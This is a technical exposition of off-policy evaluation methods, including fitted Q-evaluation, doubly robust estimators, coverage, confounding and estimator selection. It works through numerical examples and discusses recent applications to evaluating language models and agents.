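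Bellman completeness rules this out. It requires the class to contain the exact regression targets computed from any of its functions. Here it fails because the targets are equal in both states, and only w = 0 gives equal values. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) explains that completeness stops approximation errors from multiplying from stage to stage, and that having the true Q in the class does not imply completeness. Completeness is also awkward in practice. Adding functions to a class can break it, because the class must then contain their targets too.

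*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) removes the need for Bellman completeness by weighting the regression towards the states and actions that the target policy visits. In the two-state example, the policy spends nearly all its time in state 2. With all the weight there, each round multiplies w by 0.99, and the estimate falls to the correct value of 0. The weights must be estimated from the data, and the paper's error bound multiplies their error by the smaller of two measures of misspecification. Good weights can therefore make up for a lack of completeness, but if the class does not contain the true Q, some error remains even with perfect weights.

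When the data cover the target policy's actions poorly, Q̂ has to extrapolate. Each regression target uses Q̂ at the target policy's next action, even if the data contain no example of that action in a similar state. The next round then fits to this extrapolated value as if it were data. If this makes every round's targets too high by 0.01, the bias approaches 0.01 / (1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.99.

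*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used FQE to score 20 policies on each of 32 tasks, and the correlation between estimated and actual returns averaged only 0.01. Adding a penalty on overestimated values raised the average to 0.37. All 20 policies came from the same algorithm with different settings, which may have made them hard to tell apart, but choosing among such candidates is a common reason for evaluating offline.

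### Simulating the target policy

Model-based evaluation estimates the environment instead of the Q-function. The evaluator fits the transition probabilities, the rewards and the distribution of starting states, then runs the target policy in this simulated environment and averages the returns. With few states, fitting can be as simple as counting. If action a in state s led to s′ in 30 of 100 logged cases, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.3. Jiang and Li note that when every state-action pair appears often enough, such estimates have low variance and negligible bias. Jiang and Xie point out that FQE gives the same answer in this case if the regression can represent any function. The two methods differ when there are too many states to estimate by counting and the model has to generalise.

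Small transition errors then compound. Suppose a patient on some treatment has a 99% chance of staying stable each hour, but the model's estimate is 98%. Over 120 hours, the true chance of staying stable throughout is 30%, while the model's estimate is 9%. The simulation may also reach states that the logs don't contain, after which each step depends on extrapolation.

A model that predicts the logs well on average can still be poor for evaluation, because its average error can differ greatly from its error in the situations the target policy meets. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, point out that if analysts fit a model without knowing the target policy, it may concentrate on situations that policy never meets.

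### Correcting the model with one-step data

With a single decision, the model's estimate for a logged state s is V̂(s) = Σ π(a | s) × Q̂(s, a), summing over actions. Its error is the target policy's average of Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a). Each logged reward r provides a noisy observation of this difference, r − Q̂(s, a), for the action that was taken. The behaviour policy chose that action, so the evaluator multiplies by the importance ratio ρ = π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) and adds the result to the model's estimate:

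V_DR = V̂(s) + ρ × [ r − Q̂(s, a) ].

The doubly robust estimate is the average of V_DR over the logs. If the ratios are right, the expected correction cancels the model's error. If the model is right, r − Q̂(s, a) averages 0 for every action, so the correction averages 0 whatever the ratios are.

Suppose the logs contain 100 rounds of a choice between two actions. The behaviour policy takes action 2 with probability 0.2, and in the logs it did so 20 times, with a mean reward of 0.7. The target policy always takes action 2. Its weight is 1/0.2 = 5 in those 20 rounds and 0 in the other 80. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.4 for action 2, the estimate is

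0.4 + (20/100) × 5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.7.

If the model is right but the analyst uses a probability of 0.4, the weight is 2.5, but the residual is 0, so the estimate is again 0.7. If both the model and the probability are wrong, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

| Model's value | Assumed probability | Model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.2 (right) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
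| 0.7 (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.05 (wrong) | 0.40 | 2.80 | 1.60 |

Farajtabar and colleagues give a formula for the bias that explains the last two rows. The bias is the average of δ × Δ under the target policy, where Δ is the model's error, Q̂ − Q, and δ is 1 minus the true probability divided by the assumed one. In both rows, Δ is −0.3. In the third, δ is 0.5, so the bias is −0.15, and in the fourth, δ is −3, so the bias is +0.9. An assumed probability that is much too low makes the estimate worse than the uncorrected model's. The fourth row's estimate of 1.60 is impossible if rewards cannot exceed 1.

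### What "doubly robust" promises

An estimator is doubly robust if, with enough data, its estimate is right when either the model or the behaviour probabilities are right, even if the evaluator doesn't know which. This is most useful for data like hospital charts, where analysts have to estimate both. If a system logs the exact probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even with a poor model, and a better model only reduces the variance. Jiang and Li were interested in this benefit.

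The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy with a limited number of logs. Suppose each reward in the 100-round example is 0 or 1 and the weights are correct. The variance of one round's term is then 1.05 + 4Δ², where Δ is the model's prediction error. The standard error of the estimate is 0.10 with a perfect model and 0.12 with the wrong value of 0.4. Plain importance sampling is the case Q̂ = 0, with a standard error of 0.17. A model that predicted more than 1.4 would give a larger standard error than plain importance sampling.

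The outcome model and the model of the doctors' choices can also both fail for the same reason, because both lack whatever the charts leave out. The estimator also cannot make up for actions missing from the data. If nobody had taken action 2 in the 100 rounds, every weight would be 0 and the estimate would equal the outcome model's estimate of 0.4.

The model must also be fitted to different logs from those used in the correction. A model tends to fit its own training data too closely, which makes the residuals too small. Jiang and Li recommend dividing the logs into k parts, computing the corrected estimate on each part with a model fitted to the others, and averaging the results. Every log then contributes to the correction.

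### The recursive form for many steps

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences by treating each step as a one-step problem whose "reward" is everything that follows. They noticed that the per-decision importance-sampling estimate can be computed backwards from the end of a log. Its value from step t onwards is ρₜ × [rₜ + γ × (its value from step t + 1)]. Applying the one-step correction at each stage gives

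V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [ rₜ + γ × V_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ],

with V_DR = 0 after the last step. The estimate for a log is V_DR at its first step.

In the ten-step example with 0.1 per step, a correct model gives V̂ = 0.1 at the last step. If the log contains the first action there, the reward equals the prediction and the correction is 0. If it contains the second, ρ is 0, so V_DR is 0.1 in both cases. At the step before, V̂ is 0.2, and the correction for the first action is 2 × (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2) = 0. The correction is also 0 at every earlier step, so every log gives exactly 1, including those that never match the target policy. With 10,000 logs, the standard error is 0.039 if the model's values are half what they should be and 0.15 if they are three times what they should be, which are about half and twice that of the per-decision estimator.

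However, a correct model removes only the noise from the behaviour policy's choice of actions. Random rewards and transitions remain, and large weights still multiply them. Suppose that the only reward comes at the end, and that a log whose actions all match the evaluated policy's receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. With ten decisions and 10,000 logs, a perfect model reduces the standard error from 0.23 to 0.16. With twenty decisions, it falls only from 7.2 to 5.1, although the model alone would have given the true value of 0.5 exactly. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs with a perfect Q-function if the state is the entire history and the evaluator assumes nothing further about the environment.

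They also propose a variant for cases where the transitions are known accurately but the rewards are not. It replaces Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) with the predicted immediate reward plus γ × V̂(sₜ₊₁), where sₜ₊₁ is the observed next state. This removes much of the noise from transitions but introduces a bias of at most ε × V_max × Σ γᵗ, where ε measures the error in the transition probabilities and V_max is the largest value the model gives. With an ε of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99, this bound is nearly V_max itself over a long horizon, so the guarantee is useful only when tasks are short or the transition probabilities are known very accurately.

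In a simulated car task with 100 steps, the standard recursive estimator was more accurate than ordinary and weighted importance sampling for all four target policies Jiang and Li tried. Even a constant guess in place of the model usually helped. In a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did as well as the recursive estimator for two of the four policies. The variant did best on simulated data modelled on a charity's donation records, which suited it because the transition model was almost exact and the reward model was not.

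Multi-step bias works like one-step bias, but errors in the probabilities accumulate. The formula of Farajtabar and colleagues multiplies the product δ × Δ at each step by the ratios of true to assumed probability from all earlier steps. If the analyst underestimates every logged action's probability by 10%, the formula multiplies a model error at the first step by 0.11 and one at the twenty-first step by 0.91 (before discounting).

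### Refinements and what each repairs

**Extreme weights.** Thomas and Brunskill rewrote the recursive estimator as a sum. For logs i = 1 to n, with wᵢₜ the product of ratios through step t divided by n, it is

Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ − Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ [ wᵢₜ Q̂(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) − wᵢ,ₜ₋₁ V̂(sᵢₜ) ].

The first part is per-decision importance sampling. The second is a control variate, a quantity whose expected value is 0 and whose random errors tend to cancel those of the first part. The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) divides each product of ratios by the sum of these products over all logs at that step, instead of by n. This adds a small bias but lowers the variance, as in weighted importance sampling. In the 100-round example, WDR gives 0.7 even when both inputs are wrong, because every matching round has the same wrong weight and the error cancels. The error would not cancel if it varied from round to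 round.

**The correction can add more error than it removes.** With twenty decisions and a random final reward, a model that is off by 0.3 is much more accurate than a corrected estimate with a standard error of 5.1. Thomas and Brunskill's MAGIC estimator blends a purely model-based estimate with WDR, in proportions chosen to minimise the estimated mean squared error. If the bias and variance were known and the model estimate had no variance, the best blend in the twenty-decision example would give the model 99.7% of the weight. In the 100-round example with a model value of 0.4, the model would get only about 14%. In their simulations, MAGIC's mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. But the model's bias is unknown, and an estimate of it from the same logs is least reliable when the importance weights are extreme.

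Farajtabar and colleagues' MRDR ("more robust doubly robust") fits the model to minimise the variance of the final estimate rather than the prediction error on the logs. For a target policy that always picks the same action in a given situation, a model error Δ adds (1/p − 1) × Δ² to the variance, where p is the probability that the behaviour policy takes that action. An error of a given size therefore adds the most variance on rare actions, which ordinary regression gives the least weight because they provide few data points.

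Suppose two situations are equally common and the model must predict the same value for both. In situation A, the target's action has a true value of 0.2 and appears in the logs half the time. In situation B, its value is 0.8 and it appears 5% of the time. Ordinary regression on the rounds where the logged action matches the target's gives 0.25, and the model's errors then add 2.83 to the variance of one round's term. The variance-minimising value is 0.77, which adds only 0.17, although it predicts the logged rewards much less accurately. The estimate is unbiased with either value as long as the behaviour probabilities are known.

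Kallus and Uehara stress that a doubly robust estimate with a wrong Q-function can be less accurate than ordinary or self-normalised importance sampling. This happens even in the 100-round example, where the doubly robust estimate with a model value of 0.4 has a variance of 1.41 per round, while the self-normalised estimator, which uses no model, has a large-sample variance of 1.05.

The first remedy, called REG, replaces the model Q̂ with ζ₁ + ζ₂ × Q̂ and picks the two numbers that minimise the estimated variance. Setting both to 0 gives importance sampling. Setting ζ₁ to 0 and ζ₂ to 1 gives the doubly robust estimator, and setting ζ₁ to the policy's true value and ζ₂ to 0 matches the large-sample variance of self-normalised importance sampling. Because REG searches over all these choices, it is at least as accurate as the best of the three estimators when the sample is large. It can still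 produce estimates above the highest possible return.

Their second remedy, EMP, prevents this using empirical likelihood. It gives every log a positive weight and requires the weighted average of the control variate to equal its expected value, 0. (For a constant control variate, this means that the importance ratios must average 1.) Among all weightings that meet this condition, it picks the one with the highest product of weights, which keeps them as even as possible, and then averages the rewards. The result has the same large-sample guarantee and can never exceed the largest possible return, whereas the self-normalised doubly robust estimator can reach twice that limit. The guarantees assume known behaviour probabilities, so they may not hold if the estimate of how doctors choose is poor.

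### Language models: human labels for an older model

Developers who release a new language model often have human ratings only for responses from an older one. They can use another language model as a judge to score the new responses, but its scores may be wrong. The judge is a learned reward R̂, so its average score on the new responses estimates J_R̂(π), while the developers want J_R(π), the average score that human raters would give. A doubly robust estimator can use the old ratings to correct the judge's estimate.

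Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply this to pairwise comparisons. They estimate how often people would prefer a target model's response to one from the reference model that produced the data. They use a preference model to predict the result for new responses, then correct the estimate with the logged comparisons, weighting each residual by the ratio of the response's probabilities under the target and reference models. The estimate is consistent if either the preference model or the reference model's probabilities are right. But the ratios become extreme for long responses, and the researchers have to clip them when they use the estimator to train a model. Users of a commercial model often cannot obtain the probabilities.

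Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid response probabilities altogether. They keep the structure of a doubly robust estimator:

estimate = average judge score on new responses + Σ wᵢ × (human rating − judge score), summed over the old, rated responses.

A simpler method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), gives every residual the same weight. This works if the judge makes the same average error on both models. If the judge scores the old model 0.05 too low and the new one 0.05 too high, the correction adds another 0.05 to the new model's estimate, making it 0.10 too high.

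OTROPE instead gives more weight to old responses that resemble the new ones. An embedding model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The method then uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty depends on distance. Since the weights on the old responses are free to vary, the optimal solution matches each new response to its nearest rated neighbour. If 30 out of 1,000 new responses share the same nearest neighbour, that old response gets a weight of 0.03. In practice the researchers smooth the solution, which spreads each match over several nearby responses.

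They tested it on two sets of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They estimated the target model's win rate against a pool of opponents, using groups of language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, as judges. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten repetitions when the judges decided by majority vote.

| Target | OTROPE | Doubly robust | PPI | One large judge |
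|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Chatbot Arena) | 0.013 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.159 |

The large judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters. The gain on RewardBench 2 is less certain because OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 0.083. The doubly robust baseline was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had no response probabilities and estimated its ratios with a classifier. Combining OTROPE's two parts reduced its error for a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human responses. The error was 0.296 with the judges alone, 0.258 with the reweighted human ratings alone and 0.066 with both. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with simple word counts on Chatbot Arena, OTROPE was best or tied for best in three of four comparisons.

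OTROPE has its own version of double robustness. Its estimate converges if the judge is accurate everywhere, or if the old responses cover the new ones in the embedding space and the judge's error changes smoothly across that space. In the first case, because the weights are positive and sum to 1, the correction can never exceed the judge's largest error on the rated responses, unlike in the 100-round example, where the estimate was 1.60. The second case is harder to verify, since two answers that differ by a single "not" may be close together in the embedding space, yet the judge may be right about one and wrong about the other. Convergence can also be slow, because one term in the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of rated responses and d₀ is roughly the number of dimensions in which they vary. With ten dimensions, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many ratings.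 OTROPE currently handles only single responses, not conversations or tasks with several steps.

### Language models: simulating an agent's environment

A language model agent carries out tasks over many steps, for example by searching a shop's website, reading the results and clicking. We can't evaluate a new agent just by generating its responses and judging them, because each action depends on what the website shows after the previous one. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use model-based evaluation, learning a simulator of the environment from an older agent's logs and letting the new agent act in it.

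The simulator, ADWM, represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, produces the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action. Another network converts that observation into inputs the agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action. Other networks predict the reward and whether the task has ended. The policy's estimated value is the average total reward over many such runs. Simulators that write an observation word by word can make an early mistake and base later words on it. ADWM avoids this by producing the whole observation at once, but errors can still accumulate from one step to the next.

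ADWM also steers each observation towards futures in which the new agent's actions are likely. This is questionable because, in a real environment, the page that follows a click depends on the history and the click, not on which agent will act afterwards. The steering formula multiplies the probability of a logged trajectory by the new agent's action probabilities but, unlike importance sampling, does not divide by the old agent's. It gives the new agent's true distribution only if the product of the old agent's action probabilities is the same for every trajectory. Liu and colleagues say that leaving out this division keeps the simulation close to the data. That may well help, but it can also bias the estimated value.

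The tests covered four environments: HotpotQA (answering questions), ScienceWorld (science tasks), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping). For each agent, the researchers created five versions that replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They measured the rank correlation between the estimated and actual values, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. Across six tests, ADWM's correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.82. The mean was 0.48 for weighted importance sampling, 0.10 for FQE, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for ordinary importance sampling. The importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which is probably why the methods using them failed. The researchers attribute the positive results for weighted importance sampling to ties from numbers too small for the computer to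 represent.

These results are weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Five of the six tests rank only five policies, and the 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking an agent against noisier copies of itself is also easier than comparing two different agents of similar quality, which is the comparison a developer usually needs. The test closest to that comparison pools noisy versions of two HotpotQA agents, ten policies in all, and ADWM's correlation was 0.81 (interval 0.23 to 1.00). A good ranking does not show that the estimated values are accurate, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also requires the new agent's internal probabilities and a separately fitted translation network for each agent, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers could not use it.

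## How far off-policy estimates can be trusted

Importance sampling, fitted models and doubly robust estimators all need logs that include enough of the actions the target policy would take. Where the logs don't include enough of them, the estimates depend on an assumption that often can't be checked against the data.

### Two definitions of coverage

Theorists usually define coverage as a limit on a ratio. They use either the action ratio or the visitation ratio:

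- π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ≤ C for every state and action
- d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a) ≤ C′ for every state and action, where d_π and d_b are the shares of visits under the target policy and in the logs.

*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) treats the limit on the visitation ratio as the most basic definition of coverage. Either ratio can be within its limit when the other is not. Suppose a hospital wants to know how its doctors' current habits would work in a children's ward, but its logs cover only adult patients. The target and behaviour policies are the same, so every action ratio is 1, yet the visitation ratio is infinite for any state that only children reach. Conversely, a huge action ratio does no harm in a state that the target policy never visits.

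Importance sampling relies on a weaker condition, called overlap, which requires only that the behaviour policy have a nonzero probability of taking any action the target policy might take. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen et al., 2026) lists overlap among the standard conditions for identifying a policy's value. That probability can be as low as one in a million, so overlap alone does not make an estimate accurate.

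Without overlap, no estimator can work. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the behaviour policy always takes the first while the target policy always takes the second. The second action's reward is either 0 or 1, but we don't know which. The logs look the same in both cases, however many we collect, so an estimator must give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one case.

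An estimate can still be accurate when one ratio is large. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove an error bound that depends on the average visitation ratio over the target policy's visits rather than on the maximum. Suppose 1% of those visits go to a state-action pair that makes up 0.001% of the logs. The maximum ratio is 1,000, but the average is about 11. The number of logs their bound requires for a given accuracy is proportional to this average.

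Assumptions about the shape of the Q-function can also replace coverage. Suppose we assume that the expected outcome changes linearly with drug dose, and the logs contain equal numbers of patients on 10 and 20 units. We can then use regression to estimate the outcome at 40 units, a dose no patient received. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1 + (dose − 15)² / 25, which is 2 at 20 units and 26 at 40, so matching the precision at 20 units would take 13 times as many patients. But if the benefit levels off above 20 units, the estimate will be wrong, and we can't detect the error from logs that contain only doses of 10 and 20.

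### Good features do not replace coverage

With a single decision, a correct linear model and varied data are enough for an accurate estimate. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that over many decisions they are not. The theorem makes two generous assumptions:

- **Correct features.** The evaluator has d numerical features of each state and action, and the Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of them.
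- **Varied data.** At every step, the logged features spread as evenly as possible over all d directions, so the regression can estimate every weight.

Even so, for any estimator there is some environment with d features and H steps in which the estimator needs on the order of (d/2)^H logs to estimate the policy's value to within a constant error. With 20 features, that is 10 billion logs for 10 steps and 10²⁰ for 20 steps.

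The proof builds an environment with d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step, where d is the number of features. The target policy starts in the special state, but the logs contain only ordinary ones. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, scaled so that a linear model must give it √(d/2) times their value. This factor multiplies at each step, reaching 100,000 with 20 features and 10 steps.

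At the last step, an ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1. The target policy's value is 0 if the two are equally likely, and 1 if +1 has a probability of 50.0005%. No other logged quantity differs between the two cases, so the evaluator has to detect a bias of five in a million from these rewards alone, which takes billions of samples.

Wang and colleagues describe two conditions, either of which can limit FQE's error. The first is Bellman completeness, which keeps errors from multiplying. The second is a small shift between the data and the target policy. Their bound on the squared error grows by a shift factor at each step, so over 20 steps a factor of 1.1 raises the bound about sevenfold, while a factor of 2 raises it about a millionfold.

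The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that typical tasks are this hard. The visitation ratio in the example is also infinite, because the target policy spends its time in states that the logs never contain. The theorem shows that good features, such as those from a large pretrained network, cannot be relied on to make up for those missing states. Amortila and colleagues give a more positive result for a standard linear method, LSTDQ, which assumes only that the target policy's Q-function is linear in the features. Its error scales with a coverage number, which measures how the features evolve from step to step, divided by the square root of the number of logs. The coverage number can be enormous, so this result does not contradict the theorem.

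### Unmeasured confounding

Estimates can be badly wrong even with excellent coverage. Suppose half the patients with the same recorded state are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, but the chart omits it. A drug lowers mortality from 60% to 50% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. An estimate based on the charts would therefore put mortality at 42% with the drug and 28% without it, making the drug appear harmful even though it helps both groups.

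| Rule | True mortality | Mortality estimated from the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 30% | 42% |
| Treat no one | 40% | 28% |

The drug helps every patient, but it looks harmful in the charts because the treated patients were sicker to begin with, and the recorded state doesn't include that difference. Half of all patients with this recorded state received the drug, so no per-action importance ratio exceeds 2. More logs would not correct the estimates, because they would omit the same information.

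Ignorability is the assumption that the recorded state captures every relevant reason for a treatment, and it fails here. Evaluators cannot confirm it from the logs, because a drug that really raised mortality from 28% to 42% could produce identical charts. They have to argue for it from knowledge of how doctors choose treatments and what doctors record.

*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports results from a learned simulator, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator to "triangulate policy value". These methods fail in different ways when a model is poor or the weights are extreme, so disagreement between them is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all four use the same charts and would share any error from confounding.

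### How benchmarks score estimators

To measure an estimator's error, researchers need the target policy's true value, so most benchmarks use simulators where they can also run that policy. In an early large comparison, Voloshin and colleagues (2019) varied conditions such as task length and the mismatch between the target policy and the policy that collected the data. They gave guidelines for matching estimators to tasks rather than recommending one for every task. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (DOPE or DeepOPE), by Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), supplies target policies to evaluate using public offline datasets.

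DOPE scores estimators by their absolute error, by the rank correlation between estimated and true values, and by regret, here the value lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. An estimator can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

| Estimates | Mean error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 109, 102 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 9, 10, 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
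| 10, 9, 11 | 3 | −0.5 | 8 |

Which measure matters depends on the decision. The estimates in the top row would mislead anyone deciding whether to deploy a policy, but they correctly identify the best of the three. In the bottom row, two estimates are exactly right, but the third overestimates the worst policy, which leads to choosing it and losing almost all the available value.

Simulated benchmarks usually leave out confounding, because the behaviour policy bases its actions only on the state that the log records. A good score is therefore little evidence of how well an estimator would work on hospital charts.

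### Why the highest estimate is too high

Developers often train many policies and keep the one with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen policy's estimate tends to be too high. Suppose 20 policies all have a true value of 1, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.32, as in the ten-step example. The highest estimate is 1.60 on average, because it belongs to the policy whose value is most overestimated.

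The same holds when the policies differ. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy, so on average it is at least that policy's true value. The chosen policy's true value cannot be higher than the best policy's, and is often lower.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also favours policies with noisy estimates. Suppose ten policies each have a true value of 1.1 and a standard error of 0.05, while ten others each have a true value of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.32 because the logs cover them poorly. The highest estimate belongs to one of the worse policies about 97% of the time.

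A developer can estimate the winning policy's value without selection bias by scoring it on logs that weren't used for training or selection, but this doesn't improve the choice of policy. Ranking policies by a lower confidence bound can improve it, because the bound penalises uncertainty. If the developer subtracts 1.645 standard errors from each estimate in the example, one of the better policies wins about 77% of the time instead of 3%. But a worse policy can still rank first if its fitted Q-function overestimates its value with a small standard error.

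### Choosing the estimator without the true answer

Evaluators also have to choose an estimator and its settings. FQE needs a network architecture, a learning rate and a training length, and different choices can give very different values for the same policy. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. When developers use OPE methods to tune the training algorithm, they ask, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" Developers can't check a Q-function against held-out labels, as they would in supervised learning, because the logs don't contain the target policy's returns.

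The squared temporal-difference (TD) error is the average of (Q(s, a) − r − γ × Q(s′, a′))² on held-out transitions. It can favour a wrong Q-function because it counts randomness in the environment as error. Suppose a policy starts in a state X, from which a coin flip leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 or a bad state that gives 0, without discounting. Half the logged transitions start in X and a quarter in each of the other two states.

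| Candidate | X | Good state | Bad state | Squared TD error | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Wrong Q | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The wrong candidate has the lower squared error because its smaller gap between the good and bad states reduces the error that the coin flip adds. An evaluator who trusts this measure will report a policy value of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

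Liu and colleagues' LSTD-Tournament scores candidate Q-functions without squaring the TD error. It multiplies each candidate's TD error by the values of every candidate in turn, averages each product over the logs, and takes the largest absolute average as the score. The correct Q-function's TD errors average 0 in each state, so its products also average 0 and its score approaches 0 as logs accumulate. The guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct, and it weakens when candidates are nearly proportional to one another.

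van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply the TD error by the difference between two candidates instead. If the other candidate is correct, this difference is exactly the error to detect. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), also subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the difference, which lets the guarantee hold when no candidate is correct. It still requires a condition on how the logged distribution relates to the target policy's dynamics. A second version removes that condition by weighting the data with estimated visitation ratios.

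Liu and colleagues built a test for such selectors using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They varied gravity or the amount of noise to create 15 versions of the simulator, treated one version as the real world, and used the Q-functions from all the versions as candidates. Each selector used 3,200 logged transitions. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable, while methods that beat it in some versions failed badly in others. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, because very similar candidates all give nearly the right value and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

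van der Laan and colleagues reused these tests and added 220 settings from DeepOPE, with 60 FQE candidates in each. The table gives the mean absolute error of the policy value after selection. The Hopper errors are in units of return, and the DeepOPE errors are fractions of the range between the best and worst target policies.

| Selector | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
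| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| PBV with visitation ratios | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The tournaments clearly beat the squared TD error, but coverage matters about as much as the choice of selector. PBV's error on Hopper is about three times as high in the tests with poor coverage. Visitation ratios did help in a separate experiment where, on average, at least about a tenth of the logged trajectories came from the target policy. Few real evaluations of a new policy have that much data from the policy itself.

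On DeepOPE, the differences between the tournaments are tiny compared with an error of about 0.6. Always guessing the midpoint between the values of the best and worst policies would never give an error above 0.5. The candidates may contribute as much to the error as the selectors do, since no selector can be more accurate than the best of its 60 candidates. The estimates might still rank policies usefully, which these error figures do not measure, but they are too inaccurate for a developer to judge whether a policy is good enough to deploy.

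### Buying coverage with extra labels

If the logs lack an action, an evaluator can ask an expert what would have happened if someone had taken it. These counterfactual annotations are expensive when doctors write them. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) tried language models instead, using hospital records of patients who received potassium or concentrated sodium through a drip. Each case is a single decision about the dose.

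The prompt contains the patient's condition, a passage from a medical reference work and an alternative dose, and the model predicts the patient's next potassium or sodium reading. A fixed formula converts that reading into a reward of 1 if it is in the normal range and less otherwise. The researchers then fit a linear reward model to the logged and generated outcomes together, and average its predictions over the target policy's doses.

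To create a known answer, they split the patients into two groups. One group supplied the logs, and the other supplied the target policy and, through its observed rewards, an approximate true value. They made the split in three ways:

- **Women to men.** Doctors dosed the two groups almost identically, so the error was close to zero without annotations and there was little to gain.
- **Patients without a relevant disease to patients with it.** The disease was renal disease for potassium and cirrhosis for sodium. Annotations from most of the models reduced the error.
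- **Low doses to high doses.** The logs contained few of the target policy's actions. Annotations cut the root mean squared error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium.

The benefit levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, by which point the doses in the combined data were almost evenly spread. Pooling or averaging the annotations of two language models did no better than using the best one.

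The results are promising for simple treatments with predictable effects, but the large gains come from a comparison with a weak baseline. Without annotations, the linear model has to extend a straight line from low doses to high ones, although the reward rises as a patient reaches the normal range and falls again beyond it. The researchers checked the language models' predictions only for doses that patients in the logged group had received, which excluded the high doses in the dosage split. The lower error is indirect evidence that the high-dose predictions were good enough. The best language model for potassium was not the best for sodium, and in a real evaluation there would be no true value to show which one to use.

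The reward is also crude. Its formula gives 0.61 to any reading 2.5 units outside the normal range, so with an upper limit of 5.0, a potassium level of 7.5, which is a medical emergency, would get more than half the maximum reward. Mandyam and colleagues say their main limitation is relying on a single laboratory value. Predicting survival or organ failure after days of treatment would be much harder, and a wrong annotation for an action missing from the logs biases the estimate in a way that cannot be corrected using the logged data.

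### Restricting the policy to what the logs cover

Developers can instead limit the target policy to actions that the logs cover well. Schweisthal and colleagues do this for systems that write text, where a new policy's exact responses almost never appear in the logs. Their method, PolicyLift, sorts logged responses into a few types and learns which type to use in each situation. It considers only types that the old system produces with a probability above a set minimum. With a minimum of 5%, for example, no ratio between the new and old probabilities of a type can exceed 20.

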